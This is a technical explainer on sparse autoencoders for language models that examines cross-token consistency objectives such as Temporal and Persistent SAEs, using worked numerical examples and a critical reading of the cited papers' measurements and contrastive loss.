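# Cross-token consistency objectives in sparse autoencoders for language models

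## What a sparse autoencoder does and why it treats tokens separately

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. It rewrites that activity as a short list of parts that people can try to name. The standard kind processes each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. Cross-token consistency objectives change the training so that some parts stay steady from one token to the next. Researchers hope this will recover what is true of a whole passage, such as its topic, as well as what is true of a single word.

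The input to an SAE is usually a hidden state, the vector (list of numbers) that a language model holds for each token at each layer. This vector has 768 numbers in Pythia-160m, a small open model common in this research, and 2,304 in Google's Gemma-2-2B. The model mixes information from earlier tokens into each vector, so a token's hidden state can contain a good deal about the text before it.

The individual numbers in the vector are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Bricken and colleagues favour superposition as the explanation. In superposition, the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the vector space, which works because few concepts are present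 at once. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. A feature is one coordinate of the SAE's code together with its direction, and the dictionary is the full set of features. A dictionary usually has many more features than the vector has numbers. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Write $x_t$ for the hidden state of token $t$. The SAE computes a code $f(x_t)$ and then a reconstruction $\hat{x}_t$:

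$$f(x_t) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x_t + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x}_t = W_{dec}\,f(x_t) + b_{dec}$$

The first half is the encoder. Each row of $W_{enc}$ takes a weighted sum of the hidden state, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of the results to zero and keeps the rest non-negative. The second half is the decoder, which adds up the directions of the active features (the columns of $W_{dec}$), each scaled by its activation. Training minimises

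$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \Big( \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x_t)) \Big) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

where $S$ penalises codes with too much activity and $\mathcal{L}_{aux}$ is a repair term for features that have stopped working. Some limit on activity is necessary, because a dictionary larger than the hidden state could otherwise copy the input without finding any structure in it.

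Bricken and colleagues penalized the sum of the activations, which also shrinks the activations that should stay. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest activations for each token and zeroes the others. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead kept the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ tokens, so $k$ is the average number of active features per token and any one token may have more or fewer. In one trained SAE, Bussmann and colleagues counted a single active feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. The low counts came mostly from the marker that opens a text, where there is little to describe. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule. This threshold is the smallest activation kept in a batch, averaged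 over many batches.

Work on consistency usually starts from BatchTopK. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) both train with $k = 20$ and a dictionary of about 16,000 features.

The standard measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), $1 - \mathrm{Var}(x - \hat{x})/\mathrm{Var}(x)$, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always returns the average hidden state. Bhalla and colleagues found that a plain BatchTopK SAE reached 0.95 on Pythia-160m and 0.76 on Gemma-2-2B, so twenty features per token left about a quarter of the variance unexplained on the larger model. FVE also does not measure whether the features are meaningful. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token could reconstruct every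 hidden state perfectly and still be of no interest.

### Dead features

Some features stop activating, or "die", during training. Under TopK, a feature that is never among the k largest activations contributes nothing to the reconstruction. Small changes to its weights don't affect the reconstruction loss, so it gets no gradient from that loss that could reactivate it. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die.

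Their auxiliary loss trains dead features to reconstruct the error of the main reconstruction, $e = x - \hat{x}$. A feature counts as dead after, typically, 10 million tokens without an activation. The dead features with the largest activations (typically 512 of them) produce an estimate $\hat{e}$ of the error, and the term $\mathcal{L}_{aux} = \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2$ is added to the main loss with a weight of about 1/32. Gao and colleagues combined this loss with starting each encoder row parallel to its decoder direction, and ended with 7% dead features in a dictionary of 16 million.

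The repair is incomplete when codes are very sparse. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) still found dead features in experiments on artificial data with an average of 15 active features per token, especially in Matryoshka SAEs, whose first features must reconstruct the input alone. Many of these features did fire, but too rarely to count as alive. When Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a third of the features in the plain BatchTopK dictionary never activated on the test data.

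### Two neighbouring tokens, two unrelated codes

Take a sentence that Bhalla and colleagues use as an illustration: "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy." Suppose, for the sake of arithmetic, that the hidden states of "plants" and "convert" are both mostly about plant biology. Let $p$ be a direction for that topic, $u$ a direction for what is peculiar to "plants" and $v$ one for what is peculiar to "convert", all of length 1 and at right angles. Then

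$$x_{plants} = 3p + u, \qquad x_{convert} = 3p + v$$

These vectors are close, with a cosine similarity of 0.9. One possible dictionary has $p$, $u$ and $v$ as three separate features, so both tokens activate the topic feature $p$. Another has two blended features, $a = (3p + u)/\sqrt{10}$ and $b = (3p + v)/\sqrt{10}$. With this dictionary, each token activates only one feature, and the two codes share no active features.

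| | Separate topic feature ($p, u, v$) | Blended features ($a, b$) |
|---|---|---|
| Code for "plants" | $p = 3$, $u = 1$ | $a = 3.16$ |
| Code for "convert" | $p = 3$, $v = 1$ | $b = 3.16$ |
| Squared error per token, two active features allowed | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error per token, one active feature allowed | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of activations per token | 4 | 3.16 |

If two features can be active, both dictionaries have the same reconstruction loss. If only one can be active, or if the sum of activations is penalized, the blended dictionary has a lower training loss. The loss has no term comparing the code for "plants" with the code for "convert", so it doesn't penalize the drop in similarity from 0.9 to 0.

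The encoder can produce the blended code by detecting only the word. A row equal to $\sqrt{10}\,u$ gives 3.16 on "plants" and 0 on "convert". The resulting feature fires on one word but adds both the word and the topic to the reconstruction. Anyone who labelled $a$ by where it fires would call it a feature for "plants", although nine tenths of its squared length comes from plant biology.

A limited dictionary size, however, indirectly favors separate topic and word features that can be shared across tokens. Covering every combination of a hundred topics and a thousand words would take 100,000 blended features, compared with 1,100 separate ones. How much the autoencoder blends features depends on the data, the dictionary size and $k$.

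Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, give the general version of the argument. Minimising an SAE's loss amounts to finding the most probable codes under some prior assumption about what codes look like. When the sparsity penalty is a sum over tokens, that prior is a product over tokens:

$$P(f_1, \ldots, f_T) \propto \prod_t \exp(-\lambda\, S(f_t))$$

Under such a prior, knowing the code for one token gives no information about the next. BatchTopK is a slight exception because the tokens in a batch share a budget of features, but the budget affects how many features each token gets, not whether neighbouring tokens get the same ones. The prior also doesn't force the codes to be independent. The same encoder often gives similar codes to similar hidden states, and Luo and colleagues find some persistence in the features of ordinary SAEs.

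Lubana and colleagues also prove that some switching has to happen under certain conditions. Suppose the hidden states near some point vary smoothly in $m$ independent directions, and the SAE may use at most $m$ features there. If it still reconstructs accurately, at least two points in that neighbourhood must have different sets of active features. The proof shows only that the sets differ, possibly by one feature. Codes with no overlap, like those in the table, are the extreme case.

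The usual data preparation removes any remaining information about token order. Bricken and colleagues ran their model on 40 million stretches of text, sampled 250 tokens from each, and shuffled the vectors so that every batch of 8,192 mixed many contexts. They had good reason to do this, since they list too many tokens per context among the likely causes of dead features. But after shuffling, each vector has no recorded position, and the vector from the adjacent token, if it was sampled at all, is almost certainly in another batch. The SAE can still pick up context that the language model has already encoded in each vector, but it cannot learn that two vectors came from adjacent tokens. Feeding in the tokens in their original order would not by itself fix this, because the sum of the per-token losses is the same in any order.

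### The complaint about token-specific features

Bhalla and colleagues begin by criticizing SAE features as "often token-specific, local, unstable, and noisy". Their standard example is a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, in which one feature is labeled "the phrase 'The' at the start of sentences" and another responds to sentence endings or periods. Someone who wants to know what a model is doing would rather have features for the topic, the intent behind a request or the writing style, and would expect each to stay active for as long as its description fits the text.

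The complaint is easy to recognise, but the support they cite is indirect. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024), one of the two works, reports that SAEs trained on artificial languages are very sensitive to training settings, and that features which correlate strongly with an explanation lack the expected causal effects. The other work concerns random seeds, and neither counts how many features in a natural-language SAE are tied to single tokens.

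In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, differing only in their random starting weights, and had a language model write explanations of the features. Among features that almost never reappeared in another run, 38.9% of the explanations contained the word "substring", compared with 11.3% among features that almost always reappeared. Explanations of the reproducible features more often referred to phrases, grammatical roles and broader groups of meaning. The complaint therefore applies much more to the features that rarely reappear than to the reproducible ones, though a feature for a phrase is still far narrower than a feature for a topic.

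Standard SAEs also find broader features. Bricken and colleagues found features for Arabic script and for base64 (a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits), which can fire throughout a stretch of such text. Gao and colleagues found features in GPT-4 that respond to one concept in several languages, or to technical ideas such as algebraic rings. The automatic labels are also somewhat suspect. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but the much looser explanation "stop" still gets a high score.

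Alternatively, the language model may be a sophisticated next-token predictor that represents little beyond shallow patterns, which the SAE's features accurately reflect. Bhalla and colleagues raise this possibility but judge it less plausible than a fault in the method. The GPT-4 features are evidence against the strong form of this explanation, and they suggest that the answer varies with the model, since Gao and colleagues tended to find more complex features in GPT-4 than in GPT-2. A more direct check is to train a probe, a simple classifier, on the hidden states. If the probe can predict the topic where the SAE's features cannot, the information was present and the SAE failed to isolate it. This would not show whether the model uses that information.

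### Two other kinds of stability

The word "unstable" in the complaint refers to a separate problem, which is that the features an SAE learns depend partly on its random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, which Bhalla and colleagues cite, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their seed. They paired up the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. 42% of features were shared for Pythia-160m, and 30% were shared for Llama 3 8B with an SAE of 131,000 features.

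That is agreement between dictionaries, not between neighbouring tokens. A feature for full stops could appear in every training run without ever being active on two tokens in a row, while a feature for plant biology could stay active for a whole paragraph but appear in only one run. The two properties may well be related, since Gerasimov and colleagues find that surface patterns are concentrated among the features that fail to reappear. They also find that these features differ individually from run to run but together span much the same region of the vector space, which suggests that different runs divide up the same material differently. An objective that links adjacent tokens may or may not make that division more consistent across runs.

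The word "temporal" is the other source of confusion. In Adaptive Temporal Masking, which Li and Ren (2025) propose in *Time-Aware Feature Selection*, it refers to training steps, and the order of tokens in the text plays no part. According to the equations in the full paper, the method keeps a moving average of each feature's activation, taken over whole batches, and another of its effect on the reconstruction error. It multiplies the two into an importance score and randomly switches off features that score low. In their workshop abstract, however, Li and Ren refer to "rapid and gradual activation patterns", which sounds like features that change quickly or slowly over a text. Bhalla and colleagues also list the method among the works closest to their own, as one that draws on a temporal signal.

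Li and Ren also have a different goal. They want to reduce absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one, much as $a$ and $b$ replaced a topic feature in the example above. They report an absorption score of 0.0068, against 0.1402 for a TopK SAE. But the TopK SAE has 40 active features per token, while theirs has 3,280. That is more than the 2,304 numbers in the hidden state, so their SAE has hardly any pressure to merge features, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of masking from that of giving up sparsity.

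## How much information persists from one token to the next

Methods that keep features steady across tokens rely on the assumption that meaning changes more slowly than grammar in text. A paragraph can stay on the subject of photosynthesis for a hundred words, while the part of speech changes with nearly every word. If hidden states follow the same pattern, the parts that change slowly are more likely to carry meaning, and an SAE could use this to find them without labelled data.

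The idea comes from research on perception. When a cat walks across a room, the light reaching each point of a viewer's eye changes constantly, but the viewer is still looking at the same cat. In *Slow Feature Analysis* (2002), which Luo and colleagues cite as a forerunner, Wiskott and Sejnowski look for functions $y_j$ of the input that change as slowly as possible. They minimise the average squared rate of change, $\langle \dot{y}_j^2 \rangle$, while requiring each $y_j$ to have a variance of 1 and no correlation with the others. Without the variance requirement, the slowest solution would be a constant, which carries no information.

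Contrastive predictive coding, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced in 2018, trains a network to summarise the past of a signal and then pick the true continuation from among false ones. Short-lived details help little with this, so the network mostly learns what the past and the future have in common. *Integrating Topics and Syntax* (Griffiths, Steyvers and colleagues, 2005) builds a similar distinction between brief and lasting information into a statistical model of text. Some words in the model come from grammatical classes, where each class depends only on the one before it, and the rest come from a mixture of topics that stays the same for the whole document.

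The premise has obvious exceptions in language. The past tense can run through a whole novel, and a bracket in a program may close hundreds of tokens after it opens. In "The old man the boat", which Lubana and colleagues use to test their method, a reader can't settle the grammatical role of "man" until the end. A single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The premise describes a tendency at best, and how strong that tendency is inside a language model is an empirical question.

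### Hidden states and their context

Lubana and colleagues measured the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on samples from the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text. They projected each hidden state onto the space spanned by the hidden states before it, which gives the weighted sum of earlier hidden states that is closest to the current one. With 500 tokens of context, this projection captured up to 80% of the variance.

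The projection's weights are calculated using the current hidden state, so the 80% measures how much of that state can be rebuilt from earlier ones, which is more than anyone could have predicted in advance. Some overlap is also inevitable, since 500 random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space would capture about 22% of a vector whose variance is spread evenly. Lubana and colleagues plot random directions as a baseline, but 500 hidden states from an unrelated document would be a harder comparison, because a model's hidden states tend to share some directions whatever the text. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 80% is specific to the document.

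They also measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states of tokens a fixed distance apart, and found that it depended on where in the text the tokens were. The hidden states are therefore non-stationary, meaning that their statistics change with position. The comparison signal here replaces the similarities at each distance with their average over all positions. This makes it stationary by construction, so it is useful only as a visual reference.

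The other measurement estimates how many dimensions the hidden states occupy at each position. Take $M$ texts, scale their hidden states at position $t$ to length 1, and let $G_t$ be the table of all their pairwise cosine similarities. The estimate is

$$\hat{d}(t) = \frac{M^2 - M}{\lVert G_t \rVert_F^2 - M}$$

where $\lVert G_t \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. This is 1 divided by the average squared similarity between two different texts. If the hidden states are spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions, the estimate comes out at about $k$. Lubana and colleagues found that it rises steadily with position, and that it stays nearly flat if they shuffle the positions within each text.

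These findings conflict with two assumptions in the standard SAE's prior. The first is that codes at different positions are independent, whereas a hidden state overlaps strongly with its context. The second is that codes have the same distribution at every position, so the expected number of active features is the same at token 10 as at token 500. Lubana and colleagues argue that concepts accumulate as a text goes on, until a fixed number of active features becomes too small to represent them.

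The overlap is the better supported of the two conflicts. Suppose that at some position every text contains exactly one of $k$ perpendicular concepts. The estimated dimension is then $k$, but each token needs only one active feature. So a rising estimate could mean that each hidden state contains more concepts, or only that texts become less alike as they go on. BatchTopK can also adapt somewhat by assigning more of its active features to later tokens.

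Neither non-stationarity nor growing dimension is evidence of slowness, since a signal can have constant statistics and still change slowly. Lubana and colleagues measured slowness more directly by using a Fourier transform to split the hidden states of short stories into slow and fast components. Roughly the lowest tenth of the frequency range contained about half of the signal, whereas it would contain about a tenth for a sequence of unrelated vectors. They compared both components with the codes of standard SAEs, using a score that is 1 when two representations have the same pattern of similarities between tokens. The codes scored 0.35 to 0.37 against the slow component and 0.54 against the fast one. Standard SAEs therefore retain some of the slow signal but track the fast signal more closely.

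This may not hold near a model's output. Lubana and colleagues' method separates what context predicts from what is new. When they trained it on layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 81% of the way through the model, the predictable part no longer dominated. They suspect that late layers discard context that would interfere with choosing the next token. If so, the standard SAE's assumptions might suit those layers quite well.

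### The persistence of individual features

Luo and colleagues measured features one at a time, because a correlation between whole hidden states doesn't show which features are responsible for it. They used BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Neither kind of SAE has a training signal that links one token to another.

Let $d_j$ be the decoder direction of feature $j$, scaled to length 1, and let $p_j^{(t)} = d_j^\top x_t$ be the projection of the hidden state onto it. The empirical persistence of the feature at a lag of $\tau$ tokens is

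$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_j^{(t+\tau)} \mid f_j^{(t)} > 0] - \mathbb{E}[p_j^{(t)}]}{\mathbb{E}[p_j^{(t)} \mid f_j^{(t)} > 0] - \mathbb{E}[p_j^{(t)}]}$$

The denominator is how far the projection rises above its overall average when the feature fires. The numerator is how much of that rise remains $\tau$ tokens later. If the projection averages 1 overall, 5 where the feature fires, and 2 at positions 16 tokens later, then $R_j(16) = 0.25$. Luo and colleagues computed this at lags from 1 to 512 tokens, excluding features that fired fewer than 256 times.

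The control used texts made by joining sentences from different Pile documents, with no two consecutive sentences from the same source. Each sentence is coherent, but the text as a whole has no continuing subject. Persistence that comes only from sentence structure should remain in these texts.

Luo and colleagues fitted a power law, $R(\tau) \propto \tau^{-\beta}$, to the decay of persistence with lag and got an exponent of about 0.32 for natural text and 0.87 to 0.92 for the control. On the fitted curves, persistence falls to about 80% of its value with each doubling of the lag in natural text, and to 53 to 55% in the control. By lag 64, natural text retains about 26% of its lag-1 value and the control 2 to 3%. The median persistence in natural documents was clearly above zero even at 512 tokens.

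This is good evidence that some document-level property persists along the directions that ordinary SAEs find, but weaker evidence that the language model carries information forward. $R_j(\tau)$ averages over later tokens whether or not the feature fires again, so a tumour feature will have high persistence in an article that mentions tumours in every sentence, even if the model recomputes the subject each time.

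The measure doesn't separate meaning from form either. A feature for semicolons would persist in a long program, because semicolons are far more common among the program's later tokens than in the whole corpus. The control doesn't help, because it would break up the program as well as the tumour article. Luo and colleagues have established that documents are consistent and that feature directions reflect this, but the claim that the consistent part is mainly meaning needs other evidence.

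### What earlier activations add to the reconstruction

Luo and colleagues' other test is whether a feature's past activations contain anything that the SAE misses at the current token. They kept the trained SAE as it was and added a correction from the activations $\tau$ tokens earlier:

$$\hat{x}_{ctx}^{(t)} = \hat{x}^{(t)} + W_{dec}\,(w_\tau \odot f^{(t-\tau)})$$

Here $w_\tau$ contains one learned weight per feature, and $\odot$ multiplies each activation by its own weight. A weight of 0.1 means that a feature with an activation of 10 adds 1 to the later reconstruction along the same direction. They fitted the weights on 200 documents and measured the drop in squared reconstruction error on 100 others.

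| Model and SAE | Error removed at lag 1 | Error removed at a longer lag | Mean weight at lag 1 | Features with positive weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 0.89% | 0.22% (lag 32) | 0.068 | 76.2% |
| Pythia-160M, Matryoshka | 0.61% | 0.13% (lag 32) | 0.087 | 91.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | about 0.40% | about 0.02% (lag 16) | 0.068 | 80.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka | about 0.40% | about 0.02% (lag 16) | 0.091 | 81.9% |

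These gains are very small, and they are fractions of the error that remained. On Pythia, Luo and colleagues' BatchTopK SAE already explained 94% of the variance, so removing 0.89% of the rest amounts to about 0.05% of the total. On Gemma, where the same kind of SAE explained 73%, the gain is about 0.1% of the total.

There are two reasons to expect a small number even if a lot of information persists. The encoder's input is the current hidden state, which already includes whatever the language model has carried forward, so the correction can only recover what the encoder failed to extract. The correction is also crude, because it gives each feature one fixed weight whether the subject continues or has just changed. The result is best read as a lower bound on what a standard SAE loses by ignoring earlier codes, but it is not evidence that the loss is large.

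The control for this test used activations from the shuffled texts to correct reconstructions of natural documents. The gain disappeared and the mean weights fell to nearly zero. This rules out a benefit from extra parameters alone, but the control is weaker than the one for persistence. The shuffled activations have no connection with the target text, even within a sentence, so the comparison can't show whether the gain comes from the document's subject or from the previous word.

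Between 76% and 91% of features had positive weights, and Luo and colleagues conclude that a sizeable minority carry nothing forward. That minority could be larger than the raw percentages suggest. If a feature with no real effect is equally likely to get a positive or a negative weight, half of such features are counted among the positive ones. The share with no effect would then be about 17% for the Matryoshka SAE on Pythia and 48% for the BatchTopK one. Either way, an objective that pushed every feature to be steady across tokens would be wrong for many of them.

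### Features that fire at scattered positions

A method that trains adjacent tokens to have similar activations assumes that information persists in the hidden state, and also that a feature for a concept should be active on most of the tokens where the concept applies. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) dispute the second assumption in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*. They observe that conceptual features in per-token SAEs commonly fire at scattered positions instead of varying smoothly, so they train on the average hidden state of a whole conversational turn. They give no count with this observation, so it is hard to know how common the pattern is.

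Results from Luo and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their Persistent SAEs give each feature a decaying memory of its own activations, and they scored the 1% of features with the longest memories for smoothness. The score is the largest change in a feature's activation between neighbouring tokens, divided by the change in the hidden state and averaged over active features, so lower is smoother. These features scored 0.206 on Pythia and 0.263 on Gemma, so their activations were more abrupt than those of the comparison SAEs, which scored between 0.13 and 0.15.

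I would not put much weight on this, however.

A Persistent SAE's memory fills the gaps between activations, so training does little to make the activations continuous. The score also depends only on the largest jump, so a feature that switches on once and stays on can score as badly as one that repeatedly switches on and off.

The photosynthesis example from the previous section shows how information can persist when an activation does not. The blended feature $a$ combines the topic of plant biology with the word "plants", and its activation drops from 3.16 on "plants" to 0 on "convert". But the projection of the hidden state onto $a$ drops only from 3.16 to 2.85. If we take the average projection to be zero, the feature's empirical persistence at lag 1 is 0.9.

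The example also shows a weakness in the measure, which is that a feature can score as persistent even when the thing it appears to detect does not persist. Judged by where it fires, $a$ detects a word, and that word is gone by the next token. Its high persistence comes entirely from the topic mixed into its direction.

The sparsity rule can have a similar effect on a feature that represents only the topic. If a trained BatchTopK SAE has a fixed threshold of 2, and a topic feature has values of 3.0, 1.2, 1.1 and 2.8 on four successive tokens, its activations are 3.0, 0, 0 and 2.8. The feature appears to be inactive on the two middle tokens, although the topic was present throughout. This might also explain some of the positive weights in the correction test, since a recent activation is a hint that the feature is still present just below the threshold.

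In other cases, the hidden states in between may really contain less. Attention layers can fetch information from earlier positions, so the model doesn't need to copy everything into every token. Der and colleagues cite Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), who found that the hidden state at a full stop contains summary information about the preceding sentence beyond what other positions hold. They also cite Geva and colleagues (2023), who found that when the name of a person or thing spans several tokens, information about that person or thing gathers at the last token. Luo and colleagues' slower features likewise fire more often than expected at punctuation and conjunctions.

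The choice of training objective depends on which explanation is right. If the topic is still present between activations, hidden in blended features or below the threshold, rewarding similar codes on adjacent tokens could help the autoencoder recover it. But if the model has stored the topic mainly at the full stop, the same reward would push a feature to fire on tokens whose hidden states contain little of it. To distinguish the two cases, one could compute $R_j(\tau)$ only over later tokens where the feature is inactive, and train a probe for the topic on those same tokens.

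## The contrastive loss between adjacent tokens

The Temporal SAE (T-SAE) of Bhalla and colleagues directly rewards similar codes on adjacent tokens. During training, its loss compares each token's code with the previous token's code and with codes from other texts in the batch. The loss is low when the previous token's code is similar and the codes from other texts are not. The idea comes from contrastive predictive coding.

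This is a soft objective. The SAE can still give two neighbours different codes if that reduces the reconstruction error by enough.

### From pairs of tokens to a loss

Bhalla and colleagues load hidden states in pairs, $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$, and shuffle the pairs rather than the individual states. Each batch then has $N$ pairs from many different texts.

The same encoder processes both members. Only the high-level features, which are the first fifth of the dictionary, take part in the comparison. Let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the high-level part of the code for the current token in pair $i$, and $z_{t-1}^{(i)}$ the same part for the previous token. The next step is to compute the cosine similarity $s$ between every current token's code and every previous token's code. This gives a table of $N \times N$ similarities with the true pairs on the diagonal. The loss is

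$$\mathcal{L}_{contr} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)})}{\sum_{j} \exp s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)})} \; - \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s(z_t^{(j)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)})}{\sum_{i} \exp s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)})}$$

Each fraction is a softmax, which turns a list of similarities into shares that add up to 1. The first term measures how similar a current token's code is to its own predecessor's code, relative to the codes of all the previous tokens in the batch. The second term swaps the roles and compares a previous token's code with the codes of all the current tokens. The codes from the other pairs are called negatives.

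Training adds $\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{contr}$ to the reconstruction loss, with a default weight $\alpha$ of 1.0. The low-level features have no consistency term.

Here is an invented batch of four pairs. Two come from texts on plant biology and genetics, one from a court ruling and one from a computer program.

| Current token from | Previous: plants | Previous: genetics | Previous: court | Previous: program |
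|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | **0.9** | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Genetics | 0.3 | **0.8** | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Court | 0.0 | 0.1 | **0.9** | 0.0 |
| Program | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | **0.7** |

The exponentials in the first row are 2.46, 1.49, 1.00 and 1.11, which add up to 6.06. The true match's share is $2.46/6.06 = 0.41$, and $-\log 0.41$ is 0.90. The average is 0.90 over the four rows and also 0.90 over the columns, so the loss for the batch is 1.79.

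The similarity of 0.4 between the plant biology and genetics texts raises this loss, although both are about biology. The formula treats all other pairs as negatives, including pairs on a related subject or even from the same document. It therefore rewards codes that identify a particular text, which is slightly different from identifying a topic.

The loss can distinguish between the two dictionaries in the photosynthesis example, which had the same reconstruction error when two features could be active. With a separate topic feature, the codes for "plants" and "convert" are $(3, 1, 0)$ and $(3, 0, 1)$, and their similarity is 0.9. With blended features, their similarity is 0. If both tokens have a similarity of 0 with the tokens in three other pairs, the contrastive loss for this pair is 0.80 in each direction with the separate feature and 1.39 with the blended ones.

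Bhalla and colleagues describe the aim as making the encoder's raw outputs similar, but the formula uses activations after the sparsity rule has set the small ones to zero, and a zeroed activation passes back no gradient. Suppose a topic feature has an activation of 3.0 on one token and falls just below the threshold on the next. The loss can't directly raise the second activation, but it can make the two codes more similar by lowering the 3.0 or by strengthening other features that are active on both tokens. The loss can reinforce a feature only if it already fires on both tokens in some pairs, so a topic feature that fires only at scattered positions may get weaker instead of starting to fire on the tokens in between.

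### The range of the loss

SAE activations are never negative, so the similarity between two codes lies between 0 and 1, whereas in most other uses of contrastive losses it can go down to −1. This smaller range sets a lower bound on the loss.

If all the codes in a batch are identical, every similarity is 1 and every softmax gives equal shares. The loss in each direction is then $\log N$. The best possible case is a similarity of 1 for every true pair and 0 for everything else, which gives

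$$\log\!\left(1 + \frac{N-1}{e}\right)$$

With 4 pairs, the loss per direction is 1.39 if the codes are identical and 0.74 if they are perfect. With 1,024 pairs, the two values are 6.93 and 5.93. The difference never exceeds 1, whatever the batch size. Even with perfect codes, the softmax over 1,024 candidates assigns the true match a probability of only 0.27%. Someone watching the training curve at this batch size could easily mistake a loss of 5.95 for failure when the codes are almost perfect.

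Contrastive losses usually avoid this by dividing the similarities by a small number called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the lowest possible loss with 1,024 pairs drops to 0.05, while identical codes still give 6.93. The T-SAE formula has no temperature, including in the version Bhalla and colleagues published at a conference in 2026. Their released code could contain a temperature that the papers leave out, so the figures here apply to the published formula.

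The loss has a narrow range but still pulls neighbours together strongly. Let $p_{ii}$ be the share that the softmax gives to the true match. A small increase in that match's similarity lowers the loss by $1 - p_{ii}$ times the increase. With 1,024 pairs and no temperature, $p_{ii}$ never exceeds 0.27%, so this pull stays between 0.997 and 0.999 throughout training. With a temperature of 0.1 and negatives at 0, the pull falls by almost nine tenths as the similarity rises from 0 to 0.9, because by then the match is easy to identify. The published formula has no temperature, so it keeps pulling neighbours together long after that point.

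The loss also pushes the negatives away almost equally. A negative with a similarity of 1 gets only 2.7 times the push of one with a similarity of 0. At a temperature of 0.1, the ratio would be about 22,000, and training would concentrate on the few negatives with the highest similarity.

The effect of the 1.0 weight also depends on the scale of the hidden states. In the photosynthesis example, keeping only the topic feature added 1 unit of squared error per token when one feature could be active. With four pairs, it lowers the contrastive loss by 1.29, counting both directions. The topic feature therefore gives a lower total loss than the blended features if we ignore the extra reconstruction term for high-level features and average both losses over the batch. If the hidden states were ten times as long, the added error would be 100 but the reduction would still be 1.29, so the blended features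 would give the lower total loss.

The printed formula sums the reconstruction errors over the batch but averages the contrastive loss, which makes the balance between them harder to judge. Taken literally, the formula would give the contrastive loss less relative weight as the batch grew. An implementation may well average both, but anyone who copies the weight of 1.0 to another model needs to check this as well as the scale of the hidden states.

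### Negatives and constant features

A loss that only rewarded similarity between neighbours could be trivially minimised by giving every token the same high-level code. The negatives prevent this. If all codes are identical, the matching pairs are no more similar than the others, and the loss is $\log N$, the same as for random guessing.

Bhalla and colleagues tested a simpler penalty without negatives, $\lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert^2$, averaged over the batch. They also tested the full contrastive loss but paired each token with one drawn at random from the 24 tokens before it. Both experiments used Pythia-160m. The figures below are differences from the normal T-SAE. The last three come from probes that each use five features to classify tokens from MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Semantics means the subject of the question, context means which question the token came from, and syntax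 means the part of speech.

| | Squared difference, no negatives | Contrastive loss with a random earlier token |
|---|---|---|
| FVE | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Fraction of features alive | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| High-level smoothness score (lower is smoother) | +0.07 | 0.00 |
| Semantics | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Context | −0.10 | +0.11 |
| Syntax | +0.01 | −0.10 |

The squared difference penalty didn't lead to constant features. Reconstruction was slightly better than normal and more features stayed alive, probably because the high-level features also have to reconstruct the input on their own, which constant features can't do. But the penalty made the features lose much of their information about subject and context.

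The penalty on changes between neighbouring tokens unexpectedly made the jumps larger. It raised the smoothness score of the T-SAE's high-level features on this model from 0.09 to about 0.16. The corresponding features of a Matryoshka SAE, which has no term linking tokens, score 0.12. Bhalla and colleagues offer no explanation.

The comparison is also not quite fair to the simpler penalty. A squared difference grows with the square of the activations, whereas cosine similarity does not depend on their size, so the same weight can be strong for one and weak for the other. Unless training fixes the length of the decoder directions, an SAE can also reduce the squared difference without becoming more consistent, by shrinking its activations and lengthening those directions to compensate. Bhalla and colleagues report no search over weights for the penalty, so their result favours the contrastive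 loss only over the version they tested, and a tuned version might do better.

The random-partner experiment gives more evidence of what the loss teaches. Adjacent tokens often belong to the same phrase, so they share a good deal of grammar, while two tokens twelve words apart mostly have only the passage in common. When training pairs the more distant tokens, part-of-speech information no longer helps identify the partner, and the probes detect less of it.

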